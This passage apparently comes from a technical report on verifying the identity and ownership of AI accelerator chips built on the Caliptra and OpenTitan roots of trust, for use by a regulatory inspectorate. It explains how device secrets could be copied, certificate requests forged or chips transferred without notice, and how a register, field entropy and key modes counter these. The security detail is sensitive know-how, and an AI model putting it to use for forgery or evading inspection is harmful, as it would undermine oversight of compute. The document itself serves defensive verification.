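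At each power-on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the number in the fuses to get the secret that the chip uses. It does this with a 256-bit key that CHIPS Alliance calls the obfuscation key. The integrator usually writes this key into the netlist just before tape-out, so every chip of that design has the same one. CHIPS Alliance lets each company decide whether to change the key between revisions of a product.

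CHIPS Alliance would prefer each chip to produce its own scrambling key with a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips. How the key is produced greatly affects what a thief can do.

| What the thief has copied | If the whole design shares one scrambling key | If each chip has its own scrambling key |
|---|---|---|
| The number in a chip's fuses | The thief can burn it into another chip of the same design, which then has the same IDevID | Another chip decrypts the number differently and gets a different IDevID |
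| The scrambling key | The thief can compute the identity of any chip whose fuses they manage to read | The key is useless for other chips |
| Both | The thief can imitate that chip in software, and any other chip whose number they have | The thief can imitate that one chip in software |

The machine that injects the numbers has them, and the company that runs the machine may have them too. The vendor has the shared scrambling key, and so does the fab, because a key wired into the netlist is also in the layout. Somebody with a good electron microscope might also be able to read the key from a single chip. A vendor that injects the numbers and also sets the scrambling key could imitate every chip it has sold.

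Vendors have reasons to prevent theft. They use the permanent identity to recognise chips that come back for repair, and their customers rely on it for confidential computing. These incentives may somewhat reassure an inspectorate worried about a dishonest employee at the test company, but they don't address a government's concerns about the vendor itself.

Openness helps very little with this. The published RTL has only an empty input where the integrator connects the scrambling key. CHIPS Alliance accepts a written "statement of conformance" from the integrator as proof that it followed most of the rules about that key. An endorser could demand better evidence, such as the netlist and the records of the machine that injected the numbers. But no inspection can prove that nobody copied a number, so the endorser has to favour arrangements in which few people had the chance to copy one.

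### Forged certificate requests

A chip signs its certificate request with the private key that matches the public key in the request, but a script on the tester could generate a key pair and produce an equally valid one.

CHIPS Alliance admits that version 1.0 doesn't fully prevent someone positioned between the chip and the provisioning CA from submitting their own request in the chip's place. The CA would sign that request, so an employee of the test company could obtain a genuine vendor certificate for a key stored on a laptop. The attacker needs neither the device secret nor the scrambling key.

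Version 2.0 added a second 512-bit key to the chip to authenticate the request. The ROM puts the elliptic-curve request and the ML-DSA request in one envelope and uses this key to compute an HMAC over it. The hardware security module recomputes the HMAC and should refuse to sign if the results differ. A chip loads the key only in the manufacturing state.

The integrator also chooses this key and wires it into the netlist just before tape-out. CHIPS Alliance says the integrator should use a new key for each project. The provisioning CA's module needs a copy to check requests, and the fab has one in the layout. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also produce one, so every holder of the key can forge a request that passes. The change therefore stops an ordinary employee at the tester from forging requests, but it does not stop the vendor or a fab that looks for the key.

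Without the key, an outside endorser such as the inspectorate has to take the vendor's word that a request came from a chip. If the inspectorate had the key, it could forge requests, and the vendor may not want to give it that ability. One compromise would be to keep the key in a sealed module that only checks requests and that neither side can open alone.

### Where an outside endorser fits

In their talk, Trippel and colleagues distinguish three cases by who the vendor is building for. They use "owner" to mean the company that will own the chips. The last column of the table adds a point at which an outside endorser could take part.

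| Case | Who supplies the secret and reads out the request | Who signs IDevID | Where an outside endorser could join in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor is also the owner | The owner | The owner, at once or later from a secure database | At the tester, with its own module |
| The vendor builds for a particular owner | The vendor, which sends the requests securely to the owner | The owner, when the chips arrive | On arrival, in place of the owner or alongside it |
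| The vendor builds for the open market | The vendor | The vendor, before shipping | On arrival, by adding its own certificate |

A cloud company that designs accelerators for its own data centres is in the first position. It is also the operator, the party the inspectorate trusts least, and it runs the entire provisioning system. The database is an easy place to add a signature, but it contains only what the company put there, so the inspectorate would do better to have people and equipment at the tester.

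When the vendor builds for a particular owner, the chips ship with a device secret but no signed certificate. This suits an outside endorser best, because it can check the vendor's certificate requests against the delivered chips before anyone relies on them. Few buyers are big enough to get such terms, though a regulator could make them a condition of import. Chips sold on the open market arrive with the vendor's certificate already installed, so an outside endorser can only add its own endorsement.

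An endorser can vouch only for what it observed. If its staff attended the key ceremony, the supervised session in which the chips get their keys, it can assert that each key came from a chip on that tester and that the module signed nothing else. If it also checked the tester's program, it can assert that the chips generated their own secrets. This check matters because the tester can load its own firmware into the companion controller during manufacture. At a minute per chip, one tester would need about a week for 10,000 accelerators, so attendance is tedious but feasible.

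If the inspectorate just receives a list of keys from the vendor, it can attest only that the vendor said the keys belong to chips. Its signature would confirm where the list came from, and might make the vendor legally responsible for it, but would add no technical evidence that the vendor's claim is true.

If the inspectorate only saw the chips on arrival, it can assert that a device in a particular package answered a fresh nonce with a particular key on a particular day. It should run this test on its own board with no network connection, because otherwise the device could pass the nonce to a computer elsewhere and relay the answer. It still wouldn't know who else had the key. Comparing the chips with a list sent separately would reveal some substitutions in transit, but a device with a stolen secret would pass that comparison too.

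### Registering a second identity after delivery

A draft specification from the Open Compute Project describes how a party other than the vendor can issue its own certificate for a chip's identity. A data-centre operator that does so needs to trust the vendor's certificate authority (CA) only when issuing that certificate. If someone steals the CA's key a year later, they can forge certificates for new chips, but the operator's verifiers no longer rely on that CA. The operator can also check chips from several vendors with a single root key. An inspectorate would gain both advantages too.

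The draft lets the issuer choose which of the chip's keys to certify. A certificate for IDevID would not protect against a stolen device secret. A certificate for AliasFMC, the key that depends on the first changeable firmware, stops matching the chip as soon as that firmware changes. This could suit a customer who wants to approve one firmware version, but the inspectorate would have to issue 10,000 new certificates after each update to that firmware. LDevID changes only when the fuses change, so it's the best choice for a long-term register. The inspectorate can still read the firmware hashes in the certificates below it in the chain.

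The inspectorate should add field entropy while the chips are in its custody, before it registers an LDevID. The vendor must provide an interface for this. According to CHIPS Alliance, the interface should mix a number from the user with one from the chip's own generator and burn the result into the first free slot. In subsystem mode, the companion controller's firmware, which the vendor usually supplies, may do the mixing. The inspectorate should review this firmware because a malicious version could burn in a number that the vendor knows. The interface must also prevent changes to filled slots. If it reports that a supposedly new chip has no free slots, somebody else has filled them.

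Version 2.1.1 of the subsystem has four field entropy slots of 8 bytes each. Its reference fuse map, in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, lists four separate 8-byte partitions, and the ROM's command for erasing field entropy has one flag for each. CHIPS Alliance's main specification describes the slots both as four of 8 bytes and as two of 16, but the total is 32 bytes either way.

One slot adds only 64 random bits, so a thief who had the device secret and the scrambling key could try every possible value and compare each resulting public key with the real one. At ten million guesses a second on each of 10,000 accelerators, that would take about six years. Filling two slots would make such a search infeasible and leave two free for later use.

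After a restart, the chip has a new LDevID and signs the LDevID's certificate with its IDevID. CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on that signature alone, because a thief who copied the device secret could forge it. If the inspectorate registered chips over the operator's network, the thief could impersonate a chip and submit a fake LDevID. The inspectorate can prevent this by registering chips on its own test board, where it knows which device is answering.

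Version 2.0 of the main specification has no standard certificate request for LDevID. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* supplies one (SPDM is the standard protocol that a verifier uses to communicate with a device). The inspectorate sends a nonce, and Caliptra's runtime firmware returns the LDevID public key in an envelope signed with AliasRT, the runtime firmware's own key. The nonce shows that the request is new, but someone who has stolen the device secret could still forge the whole chain down to AliasRT, as long as the inspectorate doesn't yet know the real LDevID.

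The chip can store certificates from several parties. Slot 0 holds the vendor's and is read-only, slot 1 is unused, slot 2 is for the owner, and slot 3 is for a tenant who rents the machine. Writing to a slot requires authorisation, because otherwise anybody could replace a certificate or wear out the memory by rewriting it. The design provides no credential for a regulator, but the inspectorate can manage without one because its server can look up each LDevID in its own register. A slot would mainly help if other verifiers, such as a foreign inspectorate, wanted to see the certificate.

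From then on, the inspectorate should accept only the registered LDevID for that chip, even if IDevID signs another. The operator could burn more field entropy into the chip, but its LDevID would then no longer match the register, and the inspectorate would treat the chip as missing until somebody had examined it. A chip sent away for repair needs a new registration when it returns, because somebody at the repair shop may have read its fuses, including the field entropy. The two spare slots are enough for one such registration at full strength.

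### How OpenTitan's identities compare

According to its provisioning documents, OpenTitan assumes that neither the fab nor the company that packages and tests the chips can keep device secrets or certificate-signing keys confidential. Only the chip and a provisioning appliance connected to a hardware security module handle these secrets and keys. An inspectorate could ask to supply or seal that appliance. But the scheme assumes that the fab and the test company won't collude to defeat the check that a chip is genuine before it receives its secrets.

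As with Caliptra, an OpenTitan chip can generate its own secrets or the appliance can inject them; injection is much faster. Caliptra derives IDevID from the device secret alone, whereas OpenTitan also mixes in a device number, which can include the wafer lot and the chip's position on the wafer. Two chips with the same root key but different device numbers would therefore have different Creator Identities, and copying one chip's identity to another would require copying both the root key and the device number.

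The Silicon Creator's certificate authority (CA) can sign the Creator Identity certificate, or the chip can sign its own certificate and the Silicon Creator can list it in a registry. A registry lets the Silicon Creator withdraw chips individually. The buyer has to trust whoever controls the registry, which OpenTitan considers no different from trusting the CA. OpenTitan also warns that, without a shared registry, second-hand buyers may have to trust a certificate that the current owner gives them. An inspectorate could solve this problem for chips in its territory by keeping a registry, because it doesn't profit from the sale.

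The Owner Identity does roughly the same job as LDevID. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip generates a new random secret for each new owner and derives the identity from it. OpenTitan keeps this secret in rewritable flash memory, so it doesn't run out of slots as Caliptra eventually does. However, the Owner Identity also changes with some updates to the owner's firmware. After such an update or a change of owner, an outside endorser's certificate would no longer match it, and the endorser would have to register the chip again. The endorser could use the Creator Identity for its permanent register instead, but a copied root secret would remain a problem.

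### A delivery of 10,000 accelerators

Suppose the inspectorate's 10,000 accelerators contain Caliptra 2.1 and the vendor sells them on the open market. The vendor signs a list of 10,000 public keys and sends it directly to the inspectorate. The accelerators go to the inspectorate's warehouse before the operator gets them. If each test takes five minutes and the inspectorate has 20 test boards, testing the whole delivery takes about 42 hours.

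The first 9,998 chips each answer with a different key from the list. The last two both answer with key 4,711, and no chip has key 8,020. Counting the chips would not have revealed the mismatch, because the list has 10,000 keys and the crates hold 10,000 chips.

The duplicate may have an innocent cause, such as a machine that injected the same number twice after a fault. But the chip with the repeated number should then have produced a second request for key 4,711, and the provisioning CA should have noticed. Caliptra's certificates make a repeated key easy to spot because the serial number is a hash of the public key. The list instead has 10,000 different keys, so somebody may have replaced the second request with one for a key of their own. That person would have needed the key that authenticates requests, and would now have a genuine vendor certificate for key 8,020, even though no chip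 holds that key.

A dishonest operator could use both by keeping one of the twin chips in the declared data centre, running the other at a secret site, and using a laptop with key 8,020 to answer for the missing accelerator. All 10,000 keys would then appear to be in the declared building. This hardly matters for one accelerator, but it would for a thousand.

The inspectorate should leave key 8,020 off its register and ask the vendor to revoke the certificate. It should refuse both chips that share the key, because it doesn't know whether both are genuine or who else has their secret. Adding field entropy would give them different LDevIDs but wouldn't answer either question. If the inspectorate can open only a few chips under a microscope, these two are obvious candidates. It adds field entropy to the other 9,998 chips and records each LDevID with its IDevID, the package number and the date.

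Eight months later, the vendor discovers that its test company kept the injected numbers for 400 of the chips. An employee there may also have obtained the scrambling key. The vendor revokes the 400 IDevID certificates. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run a server where verifiers can check whether an IDevID certificate is still valid, and that they put the server's address in the certificate.

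The inspectorate can keep accepting the 400 chips because it registered LDevID in its own warehouse and the thief doesn't have the field entropy. If it had certified only IDevID, it would have to stop accepting the chips and examine them again. OpenTitan similarly advises owners that use their own CA to record which Creator Identity goes with which Owner Identity, so that they can act on the Silicon Creator's revocations.

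The inspectorate can't use Caliptra to withdraw its endorsement of a chip, because no general service reports whether an LDevID certificate is still valid. CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping a list of accepted LDevIDs or revoking a certificate higher in the chain. The list is simpler for the inspectorate, which can delete one entry without affecting any other chip. Changing the chip's key is a weaker way to disable a certificate. The Open Compute Project points out that a certificate that depends on a firmware hash works again if somebody reinstalls the old firmware.

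A separate register also protects buyers from a vendor that revokes certificates for political reasons. If the vendor's government ordered it to cut off a foreign customer, the customer's own inspectorate could keep recognising the chips. The inspectorate would have to be careful, though, because outsiders may be unable to tell a political revocation from one prompted by a theft that the vendor doesn't want to discuss.

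The dates in the register help if somebody steals the provisioning CA's key. A thief could put any start date on a forged certificate, so that date can't show whether the certificate was issued before the theft. Using the register's dates, the inspectorate could continue to accept every chip it had examined before the theft and refuse later ones until the vendor had set up a new CA.

### Signatures that have to last

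A chip can't replace its IDevID with a stronger permanent key, and the certificate effectively never expires. If the signature scheme is broken while the accelerators are in service, attackers could forge the vendor's signature on a certificate for their own key, or compute a real chip's private key from its public key.

Caliptra 2.0 gives each chip two IDevID key pairs, one for elliptic-curve signatures and one for ML-DSA-87. In practice, the provisioning CA issues a separate certificate for each. The chip derives the two private keys through separate one-way steps, so working out the elliptic-curve key would not help anyone find the ML-DSA-87 key.

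A large enough quantum computer could attack the elliptic-curve keys in both ways, because it could use Shor's algorithm to compute a private key from its public key. ML-DSA relies on a different mathematical problem, which Shor's algorithm doesn't solve.

The inspectorate should require both signatures on every report and record each chip's two public keys as a pair. If the keys were not paired, an attacker who had broken the elliptic-curve scheme could combine a forged signature for one chip with a real ML-DSA signature from another. Dropping the elliptic-curve signature would be premature, because ML-DSA and Caliptra's circuit for computing it are both much newer.

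The extra ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve one, and an ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes. The inspectorate's list for 10,000 chips would grow from just under a megabyte to about 27 megabytes, which a server can easily store. Storage on the chip is more limited. CHIPS Alliance's main specification recommends keeping the certificate's signature in fuses, but its provisioning guide says that the signatures should go in the larger chip's other permanent memory or on a service that the chip can reach. The inspectorate should keep its own copies so that a lost file doesn't make a genuine accelerator unusable.

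Chips with Caliptra 1.x have only an elliptic-curve identity, and an update can't add another because the ROM derives the identity. OpenTitan also specifies only elliptic-curve signatures for attestation, though later revisions may add others. The inspectorate could sign its certificates for such chips with ML-DSA to prevent forgery of the certificates, but an attacker who could compute a chip's private key from its public key could still impersonate the chip. For accelerators that will run for years, an endorser that still has a choice should therefore insist on a chip with an ML-DSA identity.

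## Transferring ownership keys on OpenTitan

The inspectorate's register shows which key belongs to which chip, but it doesn't let the inspectorate control what the chips run. On OpenTitan, the Silicon Creator (normally the chip vendor) shares that control with the owner, the party whose public keys the chip currently holds. An owner can transfer its share to another party without sending the chip back to a factory. An outside endorser might want to be the owner. Otherwise, it needs to know when a registered chip gets a new owner.

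Suppose the 10,000 accelerators have OpenTitan as their root of trust instead of Caliptra. The owner decides which firmware the root of trust runs, and that firmware can control which accelerator firmware starts. The OpenTitan project has worked out the procedure for Earl Grey, its standalone chip. Other versions may boot differently.

### Code from the creator and code from the owner

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how an Earl Grey chip starts. The ROM checks the creator's signature on the next stage, the ROM extension, and runs it. The ROM extension checks the owner's signature on a bootloader, which then starts the kernel.

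Despite its name, the ROM extension is in rewritable memory, so the creator can issue corrected versions after manufacture. It also provides "boot services", a few operations that need the creator's secrets, including changing the owner. The chip locks these secrets before the owner's firmware starts, so the firmware can't change the owner by itself. Instead, it writes a request to a small memory that survives a reset, then restarts the chip. The ROM extension handles the request during boot.

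An OpenTitan chip keeps the same creator for life, however many times its owner changes. No owner can alter the ROM extension unless the creator signs the new version. A buyer of a used chip therefore has to trust the creator, but not the previous owners. Even if one of them installed a malicious bootloader, the buyer's own bootloader replaces it.

### Four kinds of ownership key

OpenTitan describes its current ownership-transfer procedure in a document still marked as a draft. Each owner has an owner key, an unlock key, an activate key and one or more application keys. The chip stores only the public halves of these keys, in a signed file called the owner configuration.

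| Key | What the owner signs with it | What a thief with access to the chip could do | Where the owner might keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner key | The configuration, which lists the other keys | Replace the other keys or give the chip away | Offline, in a hardware security module that several people have to unlock together |
| Unlock key | The command that opens the chip to a new configuration | Let somebody else claim the chip, unless the owner has restricted this key | In a module that staff connect only for sales and updates |
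| Activate key | The command that makes a new configuration final | Little, without a new configuration that the chip already accepts | On an online signing server |
| Application keys | The firmware | Run their own firmware as if it were the owner's | In the system that releases firmware |

The suggestions for storing the owner and activate keys come from OpenTitan. Separate keys are practical because each unlock or activate command works on only one chip. An owner with 10,000 chips has to sign thousands of these commands and can't assemble a committee for each. It can sign one configuration for all the chips, so the owner key can stay offline.

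Using separate keys protects the owner key from the risks of everyday use, but it doesn't limit what the owner key can do. According to *ownership_key.h* in the source code of OpenTitan's ROM extension, a chip that can't verify a command with the unlock or activate key tries again with the owner key. Somebody who steals the owner key can therefore sign those commands without the other two keys.

Each application key has a label (production, development or test) and a value that the owner chooses. The chip uses both to derive the keys that protect stored data. Firmware signed with a test key therefore can't read secrets saved by production firmware.

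The ownership commands currently rely on elliptic-curve signatures alone, so an attacker with a large quantum computer could take over a chip. The file format can hold a second, quantum-resistant signature, and the ROM already requires one on the ROM extension unless the check was disabled at manufacture. An endorser should ask when the ownership commands will get the same protection.

### States, pages and the nonce

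At any time, an OpenTitan chip is in one of five ownership states.

| State | What the chip will accept |
|---|---|
| LockedOwner | Normal operation; no new owner |
| UnlockedSelf | A new configuration from the current owner |
| UnlockedEndorsed | A configuration from one new owner, whom the current owner has named |
| UnlockedAny | A configuration from anybody |
| Recovery | Nothing, until the creator intervenes, because the chip has no valid owner |

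The chip keeps the owner configuration in two pages of flash memory. Normally the pages are identical, and if one is damaged, the chip restores it from the other. During a transfer, page 0 holds the current owner's configuration and page 1 holds the next owner's. The chip adds a seal to a configuration it has adopted, using a key that only this chip can derive, so the seal would not match if someone copied the page to another chip.

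The firmware area also has two halves, A and B, so a new owner can test its firmware in one half while the other still holds working firmware.

Every ownership command must contain a 64-bit device number and the chip's current nonce, which is a random 64-bit number. The device number prevents anyone from using the command on a different chip. The nonce changes after every successful command, which prevents anyone from replaying an old one. The nonce doesn't expire with time, so if an owner signs an unlock command and never uses it, the command stays valid until another ownership command succeeds on that chip. The owner should guard unused commands as carefully as the chip itself.

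### An endorsed transfer, command by command

Suppose the operator is the owner and sells 500 of its accelerators to a university. It uses an endorsed transfer so that nobody else can claim them in transit. The procedure for each chip is as follows.

1. The university creates its keys and sends the operator its public owner key.
2. The operator prepares an unlock command that contains the university's key, the device number and the nonce. It signs the command with its unlock key, leaves it for the ROM extension and restarts the chip. The ROM extension checks the command, stores a hash of the university's key, moves the chip to UnlockedEndorsed and makes page 1 writable.
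3. The operator ships the accelerator.
4. The university writes its configuration to page 1, having signed it with its owner key, and restarts the chip. If the configuration is valid and comes from the named buyer, the ROM extension sets up the unused half of the firmware area for it.
5. The university writes its firmware to that half, having signed it with one of its application keys, and asks the chip to start from there next time.
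6. If the firmware starts properly, the university signs an activate command with its activate key and restarts the chip again. The ROM extension copies page 1 over page 0, makes the new half of the firmware area the main one and returns the chip to LockedOwner.

The sale requires 500 unlock commands from the operator and 500 activate commands from the university. The university can use the same signed configuration and firmware on every chip, or it can give each chip its own configuration, tied to that chip's device number.

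Most failures leave a working chip.

| What goes wrong | What the chip does | How to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The unlock command has the wrong signature, nonce or device number | Stays in LockedOwner | The operator signs a correct command |
| The new configuration is invalid or comes from somebody else | Keeps using the operator's configuration | The university writes a valid one |
| The new firmware has no valid signature | Starts the operator's firmware from the other half | The university goes back to step 4 |
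| The sale falls through | Stays unlocked | The operator signs an abort command with its unlock key |
| The transfer is complete, but both pages later become unreadable | Goes into Recovery | The creator signs an unlock command |

Aborting a transfer returns the chip to the LockedOwner state under the old owner. The operator also needs to abort if it named the wrong buyer, because an unlocked chip rejects a second unlock command. After activation, the operator's keys no longer work.

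Once the buyer's configuration has passed its checks, OpenTitan's *ownership.c* loads the application keys from both pages, so the chip accepts firmware from either party until activation. The university shouldn't trust the chip with anything secret before then.

The operator should also erase its own secrets before shipping the chips. OpenTitan lists erasing the old owner's half of the firmware area as an effect of activation, but a comment in the command's definition marks that option as "currently unimplemented".

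### Unlocked transfers and limits on the unlock key

An operator that hasn't found a buyer yet can put its chips into UnlockedAny and sell them later. The remaining steps are the same, except that the ROM extension doesn't compare the new owner's key with a stored hash, so anybody who can reach the chip can write a configuration, install firmware and activate it.

This is convenient for an auction, but it means that a thief in a warehouse could become the owner while the chips are in transit. The university would then find that the chips rejected its configuration. A more careful thief might unlock the chips again before sending them on, and the university would notice nothing. Once the university had installed its own firmware, it would still be safe from the thief's, for the reason given above. But an inspectorate that tracks who has controlled each chip would have no record of the thief's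 ownership.

The ROM extension could help with this because it keeps a hash chain of previous owners' keys and has a function that retrieves the result. If the owner's firmware reported that result, an inspectorate that knew every declared owner could compare it with the expected value and would detect an undeclared owner.

An owner that doesn't plan to sell can restrict the unlock key by choosing an update mode in its configuration.

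| Update mode | What the unlock key can do | Can the owner update its configuration without unlocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Put the chip into any of the three unlocked states | No |
| Self | Put the chip into UnlockedSelf only | No |
| NewVersion | Nothing | Yes, if the new configuration has a higher version number |
| SelfVersion | Put the chip into UnlockedSelf only, which also allows a return to an older version | Yes, if the new configuration has a higher version number |

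Someone who steals the unlock key can transfer the chip only if it is in Open mode. To sell a chip that is in another mode, the owner must first install a configuration that selects Open mode, signed with the owner key. The sale therefore needs approval from whoever guards that key, which is kept offline.

The version-based modes also save a lot of work. In Self mode, changing the settings of 10,000 chips takes 10,000 unlock commands and as many activate commands. In NewVersion mode, the owner signs one configuration, its firmware writes the file to page 1 on every chip, and the ROM extension adopts it at the next start. But mistakes are harder to undo. An owner that installs a bad configuration can't go back to the old version. It has to issue a corrected one with a higher version number, which works only if its firmware still runs.

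### The older specification and the chips on sale

OpenTitan's website also has an older specification with somewhat different rules, and an endorser could easily rely on the wrong one. In the older version, a chip is either locked or unlocked, and each owner has separate kinds of key for signing code, unlocking the chip and endorsing the next owner.

The current owner must first unlock the chip. Either the owner or the creator can then sign the buyer's public keys. In OpenTitan's example, an owner returns a chip to its creator for resale, and the creator can later endorse the buyer without contacting the old owner again. But the creator "cannot unlock ownership", so it can't take a chip from an owner that wants to keep it.

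The older specification is also stricter about attestation during a transfer. An unlocked chip reports that it is unlocked instead of naming an owner. The ROM extension also switches off the circuit that derives keys before starting the next stage, so the firmware in that stage can't use either owner's secrets.

A vendor can also disable transfer for a whole product by building the owner's public keys into the ROM extension, which gives the chip a fixed owner. The update modes come close to this, but an owner can reverse them with its owner key. A fixed owner would give a firmer guarantee to a regulator that wanted to prevent any transfer of control, though the regulator would have to agree on that owner before manufacture. The creator could presumably still change the keys later by signing a different ROM extension.

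The chips now on sale very probably follow the newer procedure, because Fraunhofer AISEC identifies their design as Earl Grey, and OpenTitan's account of Earl Grey's boot process lists the newer unlock and activate commands. The chips were in commercially available Chromebooks by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment* also reported that Google expected to have OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026.

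The rules for transferring ownership are in the ROM extension, which the creator can update, so two chips with identical silicon could follow different rules. The inspectorate should therefore get the source and hash of the exact ROM extension in its chips and compare the hash with the one in each chip's attestation.

### What attestation shows after a transfer

When the university takes over a chip, the Creator Identity stays the same. The Owner Identity changes, because the ROM extension replaces the old owner's random secret with a new one. OpenTitan gives the current derivation, which simplifies to

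```
OwnerKey      = KDF( intermediate key, owner secret, H(owner configuration, owner firmware) )
OwnerIdentity = key pair from KDF( OwnerKey, constant )
```

The intermediate key comes from the creator's secrets and the hash of the ROM extension. Without the old owner secret, the university can't compute the operator's Owner Identity or decrypt data that the operator protected with keys derived from it. The operator can't compute the university's keys either.

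The Creator Identity certifies the intermediate key, which certifies the Owner Identity. The university can follow this certificate chain back to the creator's certificate authority and then certify the Owner Identity with its own.

The inspectorate would see 500 familiar Creator Identities with 500 unfamiliar Owner Identities. It couldn't tell from these whether the operator had sold the chips, somebody had stolen them or the owner had only updated its firmware. OpenTitan's documents differ on whether a firmware update changes the Owner Identity. According to the documentation for the 1.0.0 release of Earl Grey, the Owner Identity isn't expected to change while a chip has the same owner. According to a separate document on attestation, it can change when a version tag in the bootloader changes. The current derivation includes a hash of the owner's firmware, so every update would produce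 a new key.

If its chips use the current derivation, the inspectorate can narrow the possibilities by checking the hashes in the certificate. It should expect a new Owner Identity after an update the owner has announced. If the key changes but the firmware and configuration hashes don't, the owner secret must have changed, and the inspectorate should ask why. It could also require owners to give notice before they unlock a registered chip.

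The intermediate key is more stable than the Owner Identity because it changes only when the ROM extension does. But the creator supplies all the secrets it is derived from at manufacture, so a register based on it would be as vulnerable to copied secrets as one based on the Creator Identity.

### How far the manufacturer can interfere

According to OpenTitan's draft, owners can transfer chips "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer of the chip". The claim of no assistance holds for an ordinary sale. In the university's purchase, the creator didn't sign any of the commands, though the university relied on the creator's earlier work, including the certificate for the chip's first identity.

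An owned chip enters the Recovery state if neither of its configuration pages is valid, which could happen through a hardware fault or a badly timed loss of power. The creator then has to sign an unlock command with a recovery key, and can name the rightful owner as the next owner. Since the chip no longer has a readable configuration, the creator would presumably rely on sales records to identify that owner. If the creator has gone out of business or its government forbids it to help, the chip is useless as a root of trust.

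The promise of no interference is weaker. The code in OpenTitan's *ownership_unlock.c* decides whether to obey an unlock command. When an owned chip is in Open mode, the code accepts a signature from either the owner's unlock key or the creator's recovery key, whether the command names a buyer or lets anybody claim the chip. In a comment beside the check, a programmer proposes a way to control whether the recovery key is allowed there. The project's tests, in *ownership_unlock_unittest.cc*, are written to accept the same two keys, so they wouldn't catch this behavior if it were a mistake.

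A creator could use this to unlock a chip against its owner's wishes, which the older specification rules out. The creator would still have to get the command to the chip, either through the owner's firmware or through the rescue protocol, a way of repairing a chip from outside through its pins. An owner who keeps the chip in its own building can probably block both routes.

If the inspectorate owned the keys while the operator had the chips, the inspectorate could lose control of the firmware. In Open mode, the vendor could sign an unlock command that named the operator as the next owner, and the operator could deliver it through the rescue protocol. The inspectorate would see an unfamiliar Owner Identity afterwards, but it couldn't reverse the transfer.

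The inspectorate can block this route by choosing any mode other than Open, since the ROM extension then rejects the recovery key while the chip has a valid owner. The inspectorate can also remove the ownership commands from the list that the rescue protocol accepts. Neither step would help if the operator corrupted both pages, because the chip would enter Recovery and accept the recovery key regardless of the mode. The ROM extension makes page 0 read-only before other firmware runs, so the operator would need a bug or a physical attack to corrupt that page.

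The public source also shows that the recovery key isn't the creator's only remaining power.

| What the creator controls | How it could interfere | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The recovery key | Unlock an owned chip in Open mode, or any chip in Recovery | The update mode; the need to deliver the command |
| The ROM extension | Sign a version that ignores the owner's keys | The need to install it; a different hash in the chip's attestation |
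| Start-up code for particular products | Install or replace an owner configuration when the chip starts | Inspection of the source for the exact version |
| The first identity and its certificate | Revoke the certificate, or imitate the chip if it kept the secrets | The owner's or the inspectorate's own register |

The ROM extension gives the creator the most power, because it enforces all the other rules. The creator can sign a version that runs on only one chip, since the signature can cover a device number, and an auditor who checked the general release would never see it. Installing that version normally requires help from the owner or somebody with physical access, and its different hash would change the intermediate key and that key's certificate. The inspectorate should therefore reject any ROM extension it hasn't reviewed, even one with a valid signature from the creator.

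The start-up code is a smaller concern. The ROM extension calls a function that can set or update the owner configuration before the normal ownership checks. The public default does nothing, but a product's creator can replace it with its own version. Comments in the source describe the function as a temporary measure for chips that already existed, and the developers intend to remove it or limit it to Recovery. Until they do, an endorser has to confirm which version is in its chips.

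A large buyer could avoid much of this dependence by acting before manufacture. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the factory writes the keys for checking the ROM extension into memory that can be written only once, and that these keys can differ between products, which allows for "Silicon Owners that act as effective Silicon Creators". If the factory wrote the inspectorate's keys instead of the vendor's, the vendor could not sign a ROM extension for those chips. The inspectorate could replace the recovery key with its own and remove the start-up function. But every later owner would have to trust the inspectorate for the life of the chip, and an operator might reasonably object to a regulator being able to sign the most privileged firmware in its data centre.

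## Transferring ownership keys on Caliptra-based chips

An owner has less power over Caliptra than over OpenTitan. An OpenTitan owner signs its own bootloader, whereas a Caliptra owner can only approve or refuse firmware the vendor has already signed. The procedure for changing owners is also looser, because whoever claims the chip first becomes its owner.

### Two signatures on the same firmware

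Caliptra's firmware image includes public keys and signatures from both the vendor and an owner. At each cold start (a start from power-off), the ROM hashes the vendor's keys and compares the result with a value in the fuses. If the accelerator has supplied an owner hash, the ROM also hashes the owner's keys and compares the result with that hash. It then checks both signatures and runs the firmware only if every check passes.

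This gives the owner a veto, because the vendor can't put new Caliptra firmware on the chip until the owner has signed it too. But the veto works only if the owner hash is set. According to CHIPS Alliance, if that hash is blank, the ROM doesn't compare the owner's key with anything. An operator could then generate a key on a laptop, use it to sign any firmware the vendor had signed, and start the chip.

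The owner can also check that the chip is using its key. The owner hash is one of the nine values behind the combined hash in the AliasFMC certificate, so a verifier can confirm an owner key it expects but can't identify an unfamiliar one. The chip also uses the owner hash to derive the AliasFMC key, so changing the owner key changes the AliasFMC key. The owner can't change during a live firmware update, because the ROM rejects an update with a different owner hash.

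The owner still depends on the vendor for firmware updates. It can download Caliptra's source, fix a flaw and compile the result, but the chip won't run it without the vendor's signature. If bankruptcy or an embargo stopped the vendor from signing updates, the owner would have only the versions already signed.

An integrator can burn the owner hash into fuses, but this makes the chip hard to sell. The hash can cover a list of keys, so an owner can switch between them, but a buyer's key won't be on the list.

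### Two keys and four states

The Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer specification, by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, lets an owner install a key without burning it into fuses. It covers only the owner's signature, which is in addition to any signature the vendor requires.

Each owner has two key pairs. It signs firmware with the code authentication key (code key) and ownership commands with the locking authorisation key (locking key). The chip stores only the public key from each pair.

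| State | Owner's keys on the chip | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | None | The chip relies on the vendor's keys, and anybody who can send it commands can claim it |
| Volatile | Code key, until the power goes off | Firmware needs the owner's signature until then |
| Locked | Code key and locking key | Ownership survives a power cut, and changing it requires the locking key |
| Disabled | Locking key | The chip relies on the vendor's keys, but nobody else can claim it |

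The disabled state is for owners that don't want to sign firmware but also don't want anyone else to take ownership of the chip. Hillier and Zhang advise against using it unless the vendor signs all the firmware and settings.

| Command | Change of state | What the sender supplies |
|---|---|---|
| DOT_INSTALL | Uninitialised to volatile | The public code key and a minimum firmware security version, with no signature |
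| DOT_LOCK | Volatile to locked | Both public keys and an unlocking method, signed with the locking key |
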